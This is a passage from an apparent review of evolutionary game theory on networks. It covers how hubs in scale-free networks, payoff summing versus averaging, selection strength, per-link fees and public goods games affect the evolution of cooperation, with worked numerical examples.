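| t2 | 4.8 | 98 |
| t3 − t1 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Threshold | 2.54 | 4.26 |
| Lone cooperator takes over, b = 3 | 1.004% | 0.86% |
| Lone cooperator takes over, b = 10 | 1.07% | 1.66% |

At b = 3 only the stars favour cooperation, but by so little that a simulation would need millions of runs to detect it. At b = 10 the regular network raises the cooperator's chances about nine times as much as the stars do.

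## Hubs in simulations of imitation

Two stars with linked hubs have a very low threshold under weak selection, but they hardly change a lone cooperator's chances. Hubs matter much more in simulations where payoffs strongly affect who copies whom. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperators can dominate both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks. The result made unequal connectivity a central subject of the field, because many real networks also have very unequal connectivity. A year later Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts extended the work to the stag hunt in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*.

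### Four networks and three games

Each population had 10,000 individuals, half of them cooperators in random positions. In every generation, individuals played once with each neighbour and added up their payoffs. Then everyone updated at the same time. An individual X looked at one random neighbour Y and, if Y had earned more, copied it with probability

(payoff of Y − payoff of X) / (k × D)

Here k is the larger of the two degrees, and D is the larger of T and 1, minus the smaller of S and 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, D is T − S. The denominator is at least as large as any possible payoff difference between the two players, so the probability never exceeds 1. With R = 1 and P = 0, Santos and colleagues varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1.

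They compared four networks. One was the complete network, which stands for a well-mixed population. The other three had an average of four neighbours:

- a "single-scale" network, where degrees vary but few individuals are far from the average;
- a scale-free network grown by preferential attachment, where the largest hub has about 200 neighbours;
- a randomised copy of the scale-free network, in which pairs of links had repeatedly swapped ends. Everyone keeps the same number of neighbours, but any pattern in who is linked to whom disappears.

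After 10,000 generations, they averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and repeated this 100 times for every combination of T and S.

| Network | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Cooperators die out | Both strategies coexist | Cooperators die out if S < T − 1 |
| Single-scale | Cooperators survive in some games | Cooperators stay in the majority up to a higher T | Cooperators survive in some games with S < T − 1 |
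| Scale-free, randomised | Cooperators survive in more games | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive in more games with S < T − 1 |
| Scale-free, preferential attachment | Cooperators survive at still lower S | Defectors die out at every T | Cooperators take over where they previously coexisted with defectors |

The results were similar when individuals updated one at a time and when the population was 100,000. The copying rule alone cannot explain them, since Roca and colleagues found that a rule of this kind barely helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on lattices and reduces it in the snowdrift game.

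Hubs protect cooperators against temptation much better than against exploitation. On the scale-free networks, raising the temptation to defect (T) did little damage to cooperation, but lowering the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) below zero still strongly deterred it. Many simulations set S = 0, so they test hubs in the prisoner's dilemmas most favourable to cooperation.

Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, ran a similar comparison in populations of 1,000, using a game equivalent to the donation game. Defectors dominated on a regular network at every benefit tested, while cooperation stayed high on a scale-free network. Cooperation was intermediate on networks that grew without preferential attachment and so had smaller hubs.

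### Why a cooperating hub beats a defecting hub

An individual with many neighbours plays many games, so its total payoff can be large whatever its strategy. Suppose T = 1.5, R = 1 and S = P = 0, and a cooperator and a defector each have two defecting neighbours. If both have four neighbours, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. If the cooperator has 20 neighbours instead, it earns 18. But a defector with the same 20 neighbours would earn 27, so hubs' high payoffs alone do not explain why cooperation spreads.

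The explanation is what happens to a hub's neighbours after they copy it. Suppose two hubs are linked, one cooperating and one defecting, and each has ten leaves, which are nodes connected only to their hub. Half the leaves on each side cooperate at first. The defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its five cooperating leaves and 1.5 from the other hub, for a total of 9. The cooperating hub earns 5 from its cooperating leaves and nothing from its other neighbours.

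Leaves can only copy their own hub. A cooperating leaf next to the defecting hub earns nothing and copies the hub with probability 9/(11 × 1.5), or 55%. A defecting leaf next to the cooperating hub earns 1.5 and copies the hub with probability 21%. If neither hub changes strategy in the meantime, the average development is:

| | Cooperating hub: cooperating leaves | Cooperating hub: payoff | Defecting hub: cooperating leaves | Defecting hub: payoff |
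|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| After one generation | 6.1 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| After all leaves have copied their hub | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 |

The defecting hub loses its lead after one generation, because the leaves that copy it are the ones it was exploiting. The cooperating hub is at real risk of copying the defecting hub only at the start, when the chance is about 2%. Once all the leaves have changed, the defecting hub has about a one-half chance of copying the cooperating hub each time it looks at it. It looks at each neighbour once every 11 generations on average, so it takes about 21 generations to become a cooperator.

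In this small example, cooperation then stalls. The converted hub earns only 1, from the other hub, while each of its ten defecting leaves earns 1.5 from it. The leaves have no better-off neighbour to copy, and the hub may go back to defecting. If the converted hub had two cooperating hubs as neighbours, it would earn 2 and its leaves would start to copy it.

The example also suggests why a negative S does so much harm. With S = −0.5, the cooperating hub loses 0.5 to each of its six defecting neighbours, so it starts with a payoff of only 2. Its defecting leaves still earn 1.5, so they rarely copy it, and the defecting hub still earns 9. The cooperating hub therefore spends much longer at risk of switching to defection.

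Pacheco and colleagues worked out when a cooperating hub earns more than its neighbours. In terms of the donation game, a cooperating hub with z neighbours, k₁ of whom cooperate, is ahead of a defecting hub with k₂ cooperating neighbours if

k₁ − k₂ > z × c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperating hub with 30 neighbours needs at least eleven more cooperating neighbours than a defecting rival to earn a higher payoff. A defector with few neighbours is easier to beat, because it has few cooperators to exploit. Cooperating hubs therefore tend to win over their less connected neighbours first, which gives them the extra cooperating neighbours they need to beat defecting hubs.

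Cooperators pay c on every link, so cooperating hubs pay the most. Cooperation also collapses if everyone has many neighbours. In Pacheco and colleagues' simulations with a benefit nine times the cost, cooperation could hardly survive on scale-free networks once the average degree exceeded ten.

### Who the hubs are linked to

In networks grown by preferential attachment, the oldest nodes collect the most links, and because they were all present from the start, they also tend to be linked to one another. Santos and colleagues found that randomising the network weakened cooperation even though every node kept its degree. They concluded that links between hubs let cooperators form a compact cluster among the best-connected individuals, which the many long-distance links of a random network would otherwise prevent.

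*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) also reports much less cooperation on scale-free networks with no correlation between neighbours' degrees than on those built by preferential attachment. A power law alone therefore does not explain the higher cooperation under preferential attachment. In *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2013) compared scale-free networks with identical lists of degrees and found that direct links between the best-connected nodes had a crucial influence on cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

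Links between hubs are not always enough to sustain cooperation. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) also compares networks with the same degrees but different wiring. Some failed to sustain cooperation, although they had just as many hubs, because the hubs turned to defection. A hub that can easily convert another hub to cooperation can also convert it to defection, so links between hubs probably help only if cooperators prevail among the hubs early.

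This makes the starting positions important. *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators* (2019) describes simulations that placed the initial cooperators preferentially on well-connected nodes. This placement affected the outcome on ordinary scale-free networks in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, but made a negligible difference on random networks, which have no large hubs. It could matter on random networks if they were rewired so that individuals mostly had neighbours with about as many links as they had. In the prisoner's dilemma, it then had a large positive effect, but only if cooperators held all the best-connected positions.

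Cooperation can be high even when some hubs defect. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) found this on networks that grew while the game was running, in *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*.

### The core of permanent cooperators

Many individuals can keep switching strategy even when the share of cooperators is stable. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues used the same copying rule with R = 1 and S = P = 0, on networks of 4,000 nodes with four neighbours on average. After at least 5,000 generations, they followed everyone for another 10,000 and sorted them into permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and individuals who kept switching. Over a wide range of T, the switchers were the largest group.

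On scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected core that included the hubs. On random networks, they often formed several separate cores. Defectors formed several groups on scale-free networks, while on random networks their groups merged into one as T increased, before defection took over completely.

A layer of switchers always separates permanent cooperators from permanent defectors. A cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earns k, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns jT. The core is therefore stable if no member with k cooperating neighbours has a defecting neighbour with more than k/T cooperating neighbours. At T = 1.5, a hub with 30 cooperating neighbours is safe from any defector with 20 or fewer, while a cooperator with three is safe only from defectors with two or fewer.

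Short loops also help because members of a loop support each other. The number of short loops grows with the size of a scale-free network but not with the size of a random one, and the hubs connect the loops. A single core also exposes fewer of its members to switchers than several small cores do. As T rises, the scale-free core gradually loses its outer layers, and the hubs are the last to stop cooperating. On random networks, the number of permanent cooperators drops abruptly.

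When the temptation T was only slightly above 1, random networks had more permanent cooperators than scale-free networks, which overtook them only at moderate T.

### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

Ohtsuki and Nowak's replicator equation shows that, under weak selection, a regular network changes the game that the population as a whole appears to play. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, used simulations to look for a similar change on uneven networks and under stronger selection, where no such equation is available. They measured the average gradient of selection. For each possible number of cooperators, this is the probability that the number rises by one minus the probability that it falls by one, averaged over 20 million runs. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, the gradient is always negative.

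The simulations used a donation game with b − c = 1 and a copying rule of pairwise comparison with random error. Each network had 1,000 nodes, averaging four neighbours each.

On regular random networks, the gradient was positive when cooperators were fairly rare and negative when they were common, so the population settled at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, much as in a well-mixed snowdrift game. Cooperators also declined below a point close to zero, but this had little influence. The payoffs were favourable to cooperation, with a benefit about 100 times the cost in the example that Pinheiro and colleagues followed over time.

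On scale-free networks the lower point moved up and the upper one moved almost to full cooperation. Much as in a stag hunt, cooperators tend to disappear below the threshold and take over above it, because they need to be numerous enough to occupy the hubs. A lone cooperator far from any hub does worse than on a regular network, but cooperators spread quickly once they occupy the hubs. The threshold is higher if the benefit is small relative to the cost.

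The threshold also changes during a run. Cooperators start out scattered at random, so selection initially works against them whatever their share of the population. As they gather around hubs, a threshold appears and then falls. Pinheiro and colleagues showed two runs with b/c = 5 that both started with 50% cooperators. In one, the threshold dropped below the share of cooperators before they died out, and everyone ended up cooperating. In the other, the threshold never dropped below their share, and everyone ended up defecting. An average cooperation level of 50% on such a network may therefore mean that half the runs reach full cooperation, not that half the individuals cooperate in each run.

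### How much inequality is best?

If hubs decide the outcome, larger hubs make it depend more on chance. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, gradually varied the inequality in nodes' numbers of links. They grew networks of 1,000 nodes in which each new node linked to two existing ones. A parameter α determined how strongly new nodes favoured older ones. At α = 0 they had no preference, and as α increased, the oldest nodes collected more links.

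The simulations used the same kind of donation game and started with half the population cooperating. Cooperation needed a minimum level of inequality to have any chance, particularly under weaker selection. Inequality beyond that minimum gave cooperators some chance of winning in harsher dilemmas, but it narrowed the range of dilemmas in which they were practically certain to win. When selection was fairly weak, that range was widest for α between 0.6 and 0.9.

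These "intermediate" networks are still very uneven. In a large network, α = 0.5 gives the same power law as preferential attachment, and higher values of α give larger hubs. The networks in the best range are therefore slightly more unequal than those Santos and colleagues used. The result counts against extreme hubs but does not support nearly equal networks.

Pinheiro and Hartmann also found that, where either outcome was possible, the initial strategies of the hubs mainly predicted the final one, and those of other nodes predicted little. They defined hubs as nodes whose degree was more than two thirds of the highest in the network. But cooperating hubs were not enough if too few other nodes cooperated at the start, as the two-hub example would suggest, since a hub surrounded only by defectors earns nothing.

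### Clusters of similar individuals

Real networks also contain many triangles, which large preferential-attachment networks mostly lack. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Kleineberg, 2017) investigates them by placing the nodes on a disc, where popular nodes lie near the centre and nodes in the same direction from the centre are similar. The closer two nodes are on the disc, the more likely they are to be linked. This produces triangles because two neighbours of the same node tend to be close to each other. A "metric cluster" is a group that occupies one slice of the disc.

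With T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, such clusters often formed on their own from a random start. Cooperation first declined, then the remaining cooperators became concentrated in certain slices and spread from there. Slices help cooperators because few links cross their borders. In a small example where a quarter of the nodes cooperated, 53 links connected cooperators to defectors when the cooperators filled a slice, compared with 125 when they formed a connected group spread around the disc.

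Kleineberg then compared placing the initial cooperators at random, mostly on hubs, or in one slice. They always made up half of the population. He tested each placement on two real networks and counted cooperation as sustained if the final share of cooperators exceeded 30%.

| | Internet routing network | Co-authors of papers on molecular networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5,162 | 1,905 |
| Average degree | 5.2 | 4.6 |
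| Exponent of the power law (lower means larger hubs) | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Best placement of initial cooperators | Hubs | One slice |

In some games on the Internet network, cooperation survived only if it started on the hubs. This happened in no game on the co-author network, but in some games there, cooperation survived only if it started in one slice.

The two real networks differ in several ways at once, so Kleineberg also generated networks of 20,000 nodes, varying the exponent and the clustering separately. These had an average degree of six, and the game was harsher, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 (a donation game with b/c = 3). Cooperation then almost always collapsed from a random start, however uneven the network was. Starting cooperators on hubs worked if the hubs were large enough, and worked better with many triangles. Starting them in a slice worked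 if there were many triangles and the hubs were not too large. As a rough guide, Kleineberg gives a clustering coefficient above 0.5, an exponent above 2.5 and a cluster of more than 1,000 nodes.

Hubs weaken these clusters because their links across the disc connect cooperators in one slice to defectors in others. In this way, unequal connectivity can hinder cooperation. In the harsher game, however, the simulations started with cooperators already grouped in a slice, so they show that a large cluster can survive but not that cooperators would form one on their own.

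### Agreement and conflict with other models

*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) supports a positive effect of unequal degrees on cooperation without relying on scale-free simulations. In its model, individuals sometimes change strategy for reasons unrelated to their neighbours and otherwise follow pairwise comparison. If such outside changes are common, the payoff condition for cooperation to be the more common strategy becomes easier to meet as the average degree of a neighbour rises relative to the average degree in the network.

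Calculations of the critical ratio mostly give the opposite result. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) compares four types of 100-node network, from regular to scale-free, with about four neighbours per node, and finds that more uneven networks generally need a higher b/c. Meng and colleagues found the same order when everyone updated at the same rate. But their calculations assume weak selection and average each individual's payoff over its neighbours, which removes the large total payoffs that make hubs influential in the simulations.

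## How payoffs are counted and how strongly they count

The hub simulations and the exact thresholds disagree because of two modelling choices. Santos and colleagues sum payoffs and let them largely decide who copies whom, while Allen and colleagues average payoffs and assume weak selection. The four possible combinations give these results on scale-free networks:

| | Summed payoffs | Averaged payoffs |
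|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | Cooperators dominate in mild prisoner's dilemmas | About as much cooperation as on regular networks |
| Weak selection | Threshold close to the average degree or slightly above it | Threshold above the average degree |

The entry for summed payoffs and weak selection comes from simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, who used a selection strength of 0.01. Cooperators dominate only if payoffs are summed and selection is strong.

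### What a hub gains from its links

Suppose that R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = P = 0, and that half of everyone's neighbours cooperate:

| | 4 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, summed payoff | 2 | 10 |
| Defector, summed payoff | 3 | 15 |
| Cooperator, averaged payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defector, averaged payoff | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With summed payoffs, a player with 20 neighbours earns five times as much as one with four, whichever strategy it uses. This advantage favours cooperators only once a hub's neighbours have copied the hub.

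Averaging payoffs over neighbours removes the advantage of having more of them. A cooperator can then match a defector only by having a larger share of cooperating neighbours. In this game, it needs 75% to match a defector with 50%.

On a regular network, averaging divides everyone's payoff by the same number k, which only makes selection k times weaker, so researchers who worked on lattices could use either method. On an uneven network, summing makes selection stronger for hubs than for everyone else. At δ = 0.01, b = 3 and c = 1, selection is weak for a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, which earns 4 and has a fitness of 1.03. It is strong for a hub with 200 cooperating neighbours, which earns 400 and has a fitness of 4.99.

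### Hubs and leaves play different games

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert showed in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (2014) that averaging payoffs also changes the game itself. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a star with ten leaves, each gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3 when payoffs are summed, wherever the two are. When payoffs are averaged, a cooperating hub loses 1 in total and each of its ten leaves gains 3. A cooperating leaf also loses 1, but the hub gains only 0.3 because its payoff is averaged over ten interactions. Gifts from leaves, which make up almost the whole population, therefore take more from the giver than they add to the recipient.

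Maciejewski and colleagues used a copying rule in which an individual compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with a probability equal to the neighbour's share of their combined fitness. On a large star under weak selection, summed payoffs favour a lone cooperator if b/c > 3. With averaged payoffs, they found that no benefit is large enough to favour one. Under death-birth updating, neither summed nor averaged payoffs favour a lone cooperator on the star.

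Summing payoffs can also lower thresholds under death-birth updating on other networks. Allen and colleagues extended their formula to summed payoffs. For two stars of 50 nodes each, joined at their hubs, it gives a threshold of 1.14, compared with 2.54 for averaged payoffs. When one hub dies, the other hub competes with the dead hub's leaves to replace it. If the surviving hub belongs to a star of cooperators, its summed payoff is far larger than any leaf's.

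Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated a lattice and a scale-free network over a wide range of T and S. With summed payoffs, the scale-free network had more cooperation than the lattice in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. With averaged payoffs, the gain was much smaller, and in some games the scale-free network had less cooperation than the lattice.

### How many games fit between updates

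Summing payoffs over all neighbours requires that a hub with 200 neighbours has time to play them all before anyone reconsiders a strategy. If each individual instead starts one game with a random neighbour, and neighbours' degrees are unrelated, someone with k neighbours plays on average one game plus k divided by the average degree. With an average degree of four, that is two games for an individual with four neighbours and 51 for the hub.

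In a model by Maciejewski and colleagues, a random individual either starts a game with a neighbour or compares itself with one at each step. An individual's payoffs accumulate until it copies a neighbour, and then its total returns to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scale-free network supported more cooperation than the lattice when games were rarer than comparisons. The best ratio for cooperation was about three comparisons per game on the scale-free network and about one on the lattice.

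When individuals played games much more often than they compared payoffs, the two networks became almost indistinguishable. On a lattice, some individuals happen to play more games than others. Their higher totals make them less likely to copy a neighbour, so they keep their totals and add to them. This produces a few individuals with very high totals who hardly ever change strategy, much like the hubs of a scale-free network. Their initial strategies have a lasting influence.

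This feedback depends on the reset to zero, which makes sense if copying means that a newborn replaces a dead individual, but less so if a person changes strategy and keeps their savings.

### Which strategy does selection favour?

A common test of whether selection favors cooperation compares the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. Maciejewski and colleagues found that this test can give the wrong answer on networks with unequal connectivity if new strategies arise through errors in copying.

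In a star of defectors, everyone earns nothing, so an individual that compares itself with a neighbour copies it half the time. In a large star of cooperators with summed payoffs, the hub earns far more than the leaves, so the leaves copy it almost every time. Copying errors therefore occur almost twice as often as in the star of defectors. Suppose that a lone cooperator takes over 1.5% of the time and a lone defector 1% of the time. The usual test, which compares these two probabilities, favours cooperation. But if defectors arise twice as often as cooperators, the population leaves the cooperative state and returns to it at rates in the ratio 2 to 1.5, so it spends 43% of its time cooperating.

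On a large star, nearly all errors happen on leaves, because leaves do nearly all the copying. Without selection, a new strategy's average chance of taking over is 1/N, but one that starts on a leaf has only about half that chance, because the rare case in which a strategy starts at the hub contributes the other half of the average. The correct comparison is therefore with the chance that an individual already in the population becomes everyone's ancestor, which need not be 1/N when payoffs are summed.

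### A fee for every link

Simulations that favour hubs usually assume that two defectors each get a payoff of zero when they play each other. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) instead charges each player a fee h for every game. With R = 1 and S = P = 0, a player then gets 1 − h for mutual cooperation, T − h for exploiting a cooperator, and −h for being exploited or for mutual defection.

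On a regular network with eight neighbours, everyone pays 8h, so the differences between players stay the same and the fee has no effect. On an uneven network, hubs pay more. Suppose that a quarter of each cooperator's neighbours cooperate:

| Fee per game | Cooperator with 4 neighbours | Cooperator with 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −1 |
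| 1 | −3 | −15 |

The hub has an advantage as long as the fee is lower than the average payoff per game. If the fee is higher, each additional neighbour lowers the hub's total payoff.

Masuda compared scale-free and regular random networks of 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average, starting with half the players cooperating. At T = 1.5, hubs stopped earning more than others at a fee of about 0.24. Above this fee, strategies spread from poorly connected players to hubs, and hubs changed strategy more often than anyone else. The advantage of the scale-free network shrank quickly:

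| Fee per game | Scale-free network has more cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | For T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | For T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Never |

Results for the donation game were similar. In the snowdrift game, the advantage also disappeared at a fee of about 1.

At fees of 2 or more, the scale-free network again seemed to have more cooperators, but Masuda showed that this was an artefact. Players with few neighbours lost the least and so kept their initial strategies, in some cases for more than 300,000 generations. After 5,000 generations, the share of cooperators was still close to the initial 50%.

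Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, showed algebraically that under Santos and colleagues' copying rule, adding a constant to every payoff changes the chance of copying a neighbour by an amount proportional to the difference in degree. With T = 1.5, subtracting 0.3 from every payoff makes a player with four neighbours 16 percentage points less likely to copy a better-off hub with 20. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation, while adding 5 led to high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others.

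Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, a textbook chapter with code, tested how fragile the original result is. Their baseline was a donation game with b/c = 6.3 on a scale-free network of 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Nearly everyone ended up cooperating. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
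|---|---|
| Averaged payoffs | Very little cooperation |
| Each player plays one random neighbour | Everyone defects |
| Subtract 0.25 from every payoff | Much less cooperation |
| Players choose at random 1% of the time | About 50% cooperation |
| Start with 20% cooperators | Very little cooperation |
| Lower b/c to 3.7 | Everyone defects |

They showed representative runs and did not report averages over many, so the table is a guide to direction more than to size.

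*Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions* finds that an entry fee can help cooperation if players may choose between a group that charges it and a free one. Defectors mostly join the free group, so the fee helps cooperators find each other. Players in Masuda's model do not have this choice.

### Between summing and averaging

Tomassini and colleagues divided each player's total payoff by k^d, where k is the player's number of neighbors, so that d = 0 means summing and d = 1 means averaging. Cooperation fell steadily as d rose, at every level of temptation they tried. But cooperation was more stable with averaged payoffs. When they switched one to five hubs from cooperation to defection in a settled population, about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs with summed payoffs never recovered, while the switch had no noticeable effect with averaged payoffs.

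Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, used a weighted mix instead:

α × summed payoff + (1 − α) × averaged payoff

At α = 1, cooperators dominated for every temptation between 1 and 2. At α = 0, they practically died out when temptation exceeded 1.2. Cooperation declined gradually as α fell from 1 to 0, but strategies spread from well-connected to poorly connected players at every positive α tested, and the direction reversed only at α = 0.

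Such a small weight matters because a player with k neighbours who earns x per game has a mixed payoff of x(1 + α(k − 1)). At α = 0.01, a player with two neighbours gets 1.01x and a hub with 100 neighbours gets 1.99x, so the hub still earns almost twice as much. Szolnoki and colleagues also found that cooperators occupied the hubs most of the time even when α was close to zero. Cooperation was lost because these hubs kept switching strategy and so could not convert their neighbours permanently.

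The number of links also matters. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with only defectors and let cooperators appear by mutation. As the average degree rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell with summed payoffs and rose with averaged ones, so the gap between the two narrowed. With averaged payoffs, cooperation spread mainly through players with few neighbours. These results are for a game with S = P = 0. In the donation game, cooperation survived only when the benefit was around eleven times the cost, even with summed payoffs.

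### From weak to strong selection

Weak selection makes exact results possible, but a strategy favoured under weak selection may lose when payoffs matter more. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, studied when this happens in well-mixed populations where individuals imitate each other and new strategies are rare. In games with two players and two strategies, the strategy that is more common under weak selection is also more common at any other strength. This can fail with more players or strategies. In one group game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, weak selection favoured punishers most, but moderate selection favoured defectors. In randomly generated two-player games with three strategies, the ranking of strategies changed at least once in about a quarter of cases. Even if the weakest and strongest selection give the same ranking,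 an intermediate strength can give a different one.

Selection strength can change which strategy is favoured on a network, even in games with two players and two strategies. On a large ring under death-birth updating, weak selection favours cooperation if 3R + S > T + 3P, while selection at full strength favours it if R(R + S) > P(T + P). In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 11, R = 10, P = 6 and S = 0, the first condition holds, since 30 > 29, but the second fails, since 100 < 102. Cooperators win under weak selection and lose at full strength, though by small margins.

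For larger and less regular networks, most evidence between the limits of weak and strong selection comes from simulations. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, reports simulations on scale-free networks and clustered lattices at several selection strengths. As selection became weaker, both networks had less influence, and their effects on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game became more symmetrical. The review concludes that results from the two limits are not comparable. This fits the difference between the hub simulations and the exact theory. In the simulations, a player never copies a neighbour who earned less, so a rich hub rarely changes its strategy. Under weak selection, the hub copies poorer neighbours nearly as often as it would by chance.

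The realistic strength of selection depends on the population. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) cites experiments suggesting that payoffs may have only a weak influence on how people change strategy. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* gives the peppered moth as an example of strong selection in nature. Dark moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees where the moths hid from birds. This selection came from predators rather than from a game between moths, so the example is weak evidence of how strongly cooperation affects survival.

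### Which method suits which setting

If payoffs stand for offspring, summing is the natural choice, because offspring from separate encounters add up. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023) takes this view, and notes that individuals in a finite population receive payoffs from the games they play, not an average over the whole population. The argument assumes that an animal with more partners has more encounters. If time limits every animal to the same number of encounters, averaging is more accurate.

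Money earned from different contacts also adds up, but contacts take time and money to maintain. Tomassini and colleagues suggest that averaging payoffs over contacts roughly accounts for this. An explicit fee per contact, like Masuda's, seems better, because averaging only removes the hub's advantage, while a high enough fee makes the hub the poorest player on the network.

If people imitate success, the right way to count payoffs depends on what they can see. Someone who envies a trader's house responds to total earnings, while someone who compares profit per deal responds to an average. Pacheco and colleagues interpret summed payoffs as social success, which fits the first case but not the second.

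Maciejewski and colleagues prefer summing payoffs when comparing networks, because everyone then plays the same game. Tomassini and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the outcome when payoffs are averaged. It can when they are summed, so the constant has to be based on evidence. The important quantity is what two defectors gain or lose by meeting at all. Masuda's results suggest that if they lose more than a little, hubs no longer help cooperation.

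## Public goods and who gains from them

Many joint projects involve more than two people, who pay into something that all of them then use. In a public goods game, each of G players either pays c into a common pool or pays nothing. The pool grows by a synergy factor r, which is greater than 1, and all G players get an equal share of it, whether or not they paid. If g of them contribute, the payoffs are

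contributor: rcg/G − c

defector: rcg/G

Suppose that four players can each contribute 1 and that r = 2. If all four contribute, each gets 2 back and gains 1. If one stops contributing, everyone's share falls to 1.5. The defector gains the full 1.5, while the three contributors gain only 0.5 each.

A player who contributes c gets rc/G of it back. If r is below G, contributing costs the player more than it returns, whatever the others do. The contributor in effect gives rc/G to each of the other players at a net cost of c − rc/G, so the game is a donation game with the whole group at once. If r is above G, contributing returns more than it costs, so there is no dilemma. In the results below, selection favours cooperation on some networks only when r is above G.

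### Groups on a network

In the standard network version, each individual hosts one group, made up of itself and its neighbours. An individual with k neighbours therefore plays in k + 1 groups, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. Two individuals who are not linked still play in the same group if they share a neighbour.

Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, give an example with two linked individuals. The cooperator has three neighbours and the defector has two. With c = 1, their groups are:

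| Host of the group | Members | Contributors | Share for each member | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 4 | 2 | r/2 | Both |
| The defector | 3 | 1 | r/3 | Both |
| The cooperator's second neighbour | 5 | 3 | 3r/5 | Only the cooperator |
| The cooperator's third neighbour | 3 | 2 | 2r/3 | Only the cooperator |
| The defector's other neighbour | Any number | 0 | 0 | Only the defector |

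The cooperator earns an average of 21r/40 − 1 per group, and the defector earns an average of 5r/18. In each of the two groups they share, the defector earns 1 more than the cooperator. The cooperator can make up the difference only in its other groups, which contain more contributors. It earns more on average than the defector if r is greater than 360/89, or about 4.

### A fixed total or a fixed amount per group

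A hub belongs to many groups, so it matters whether a cooperator contributes c to each group or divides a single c among them. In 2008 Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco compared these two conventions in *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games*. Like the earlier hub simulations, theirs used summed payoffs and strong selection. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than regular ones, and the gain was much larger when each cooperator divided a single c among its groups.

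A star with 20 leaves shows why. Take r = 1.5, which is below the size of even the smallest group, and let half of the leaves cooperate:

| | 1 to each group | 1 in total |
|---|---|---|
| What a cooperating hub pays | 21 | 1 |
| Payoff of a cooperating hub | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Payoff of a defecting hub | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Payoff of a defecting leaf next to a cooperating hub | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Additional cooperating leaves a cooperating hub needs to out-earn a defecting one | 8 | 1 |

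A cooperating hub that contributes separately to every group gives up most of its income. If it contributes a fixed total instead, it gives up very little and still collects from every cooperating leaf, so it needs only one more cooperating leaf than a defecting hub to earn more. Its defecting leaves also earn much less than it does, so they are likely to copy it. Cooperation spreads from hubs to their neighbours as in the two-player simulations, but the cooperating hubs have a much smaller disadvantage to overcome.

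The fixed total also means that a hub contributes very little to each group. The hub in the example contributes 1/21 to each leaf's group, while a cooperating leaf contributes 1/2. Cooperation spreads because the best-connected individuals give each partner so little that they can cooperate and still do well.

### The condition for any network

In *Public goods games on any population structure* (2026), Wang and Su extend the exact theory of the donation game to public goods games. A cooperator pays c into each group, payoffs are averages over groups, and selection is weak. Because each contribution adds the same amount to the pool however many others contribute, the calculation needs only pairs of individuals and their coalescence times (the average time it takes to trace two individuals' strategies back to a common source). Cooperation is favoured if

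r > τ/Υ

where τ is the average coalescence time between two rivals, and Υ measures how much more a cooperator than its rival receives from the groups each belongs to, per unit of r. Rivals are one step apart under pairwise comparison and two steps apart under death-birth updating.

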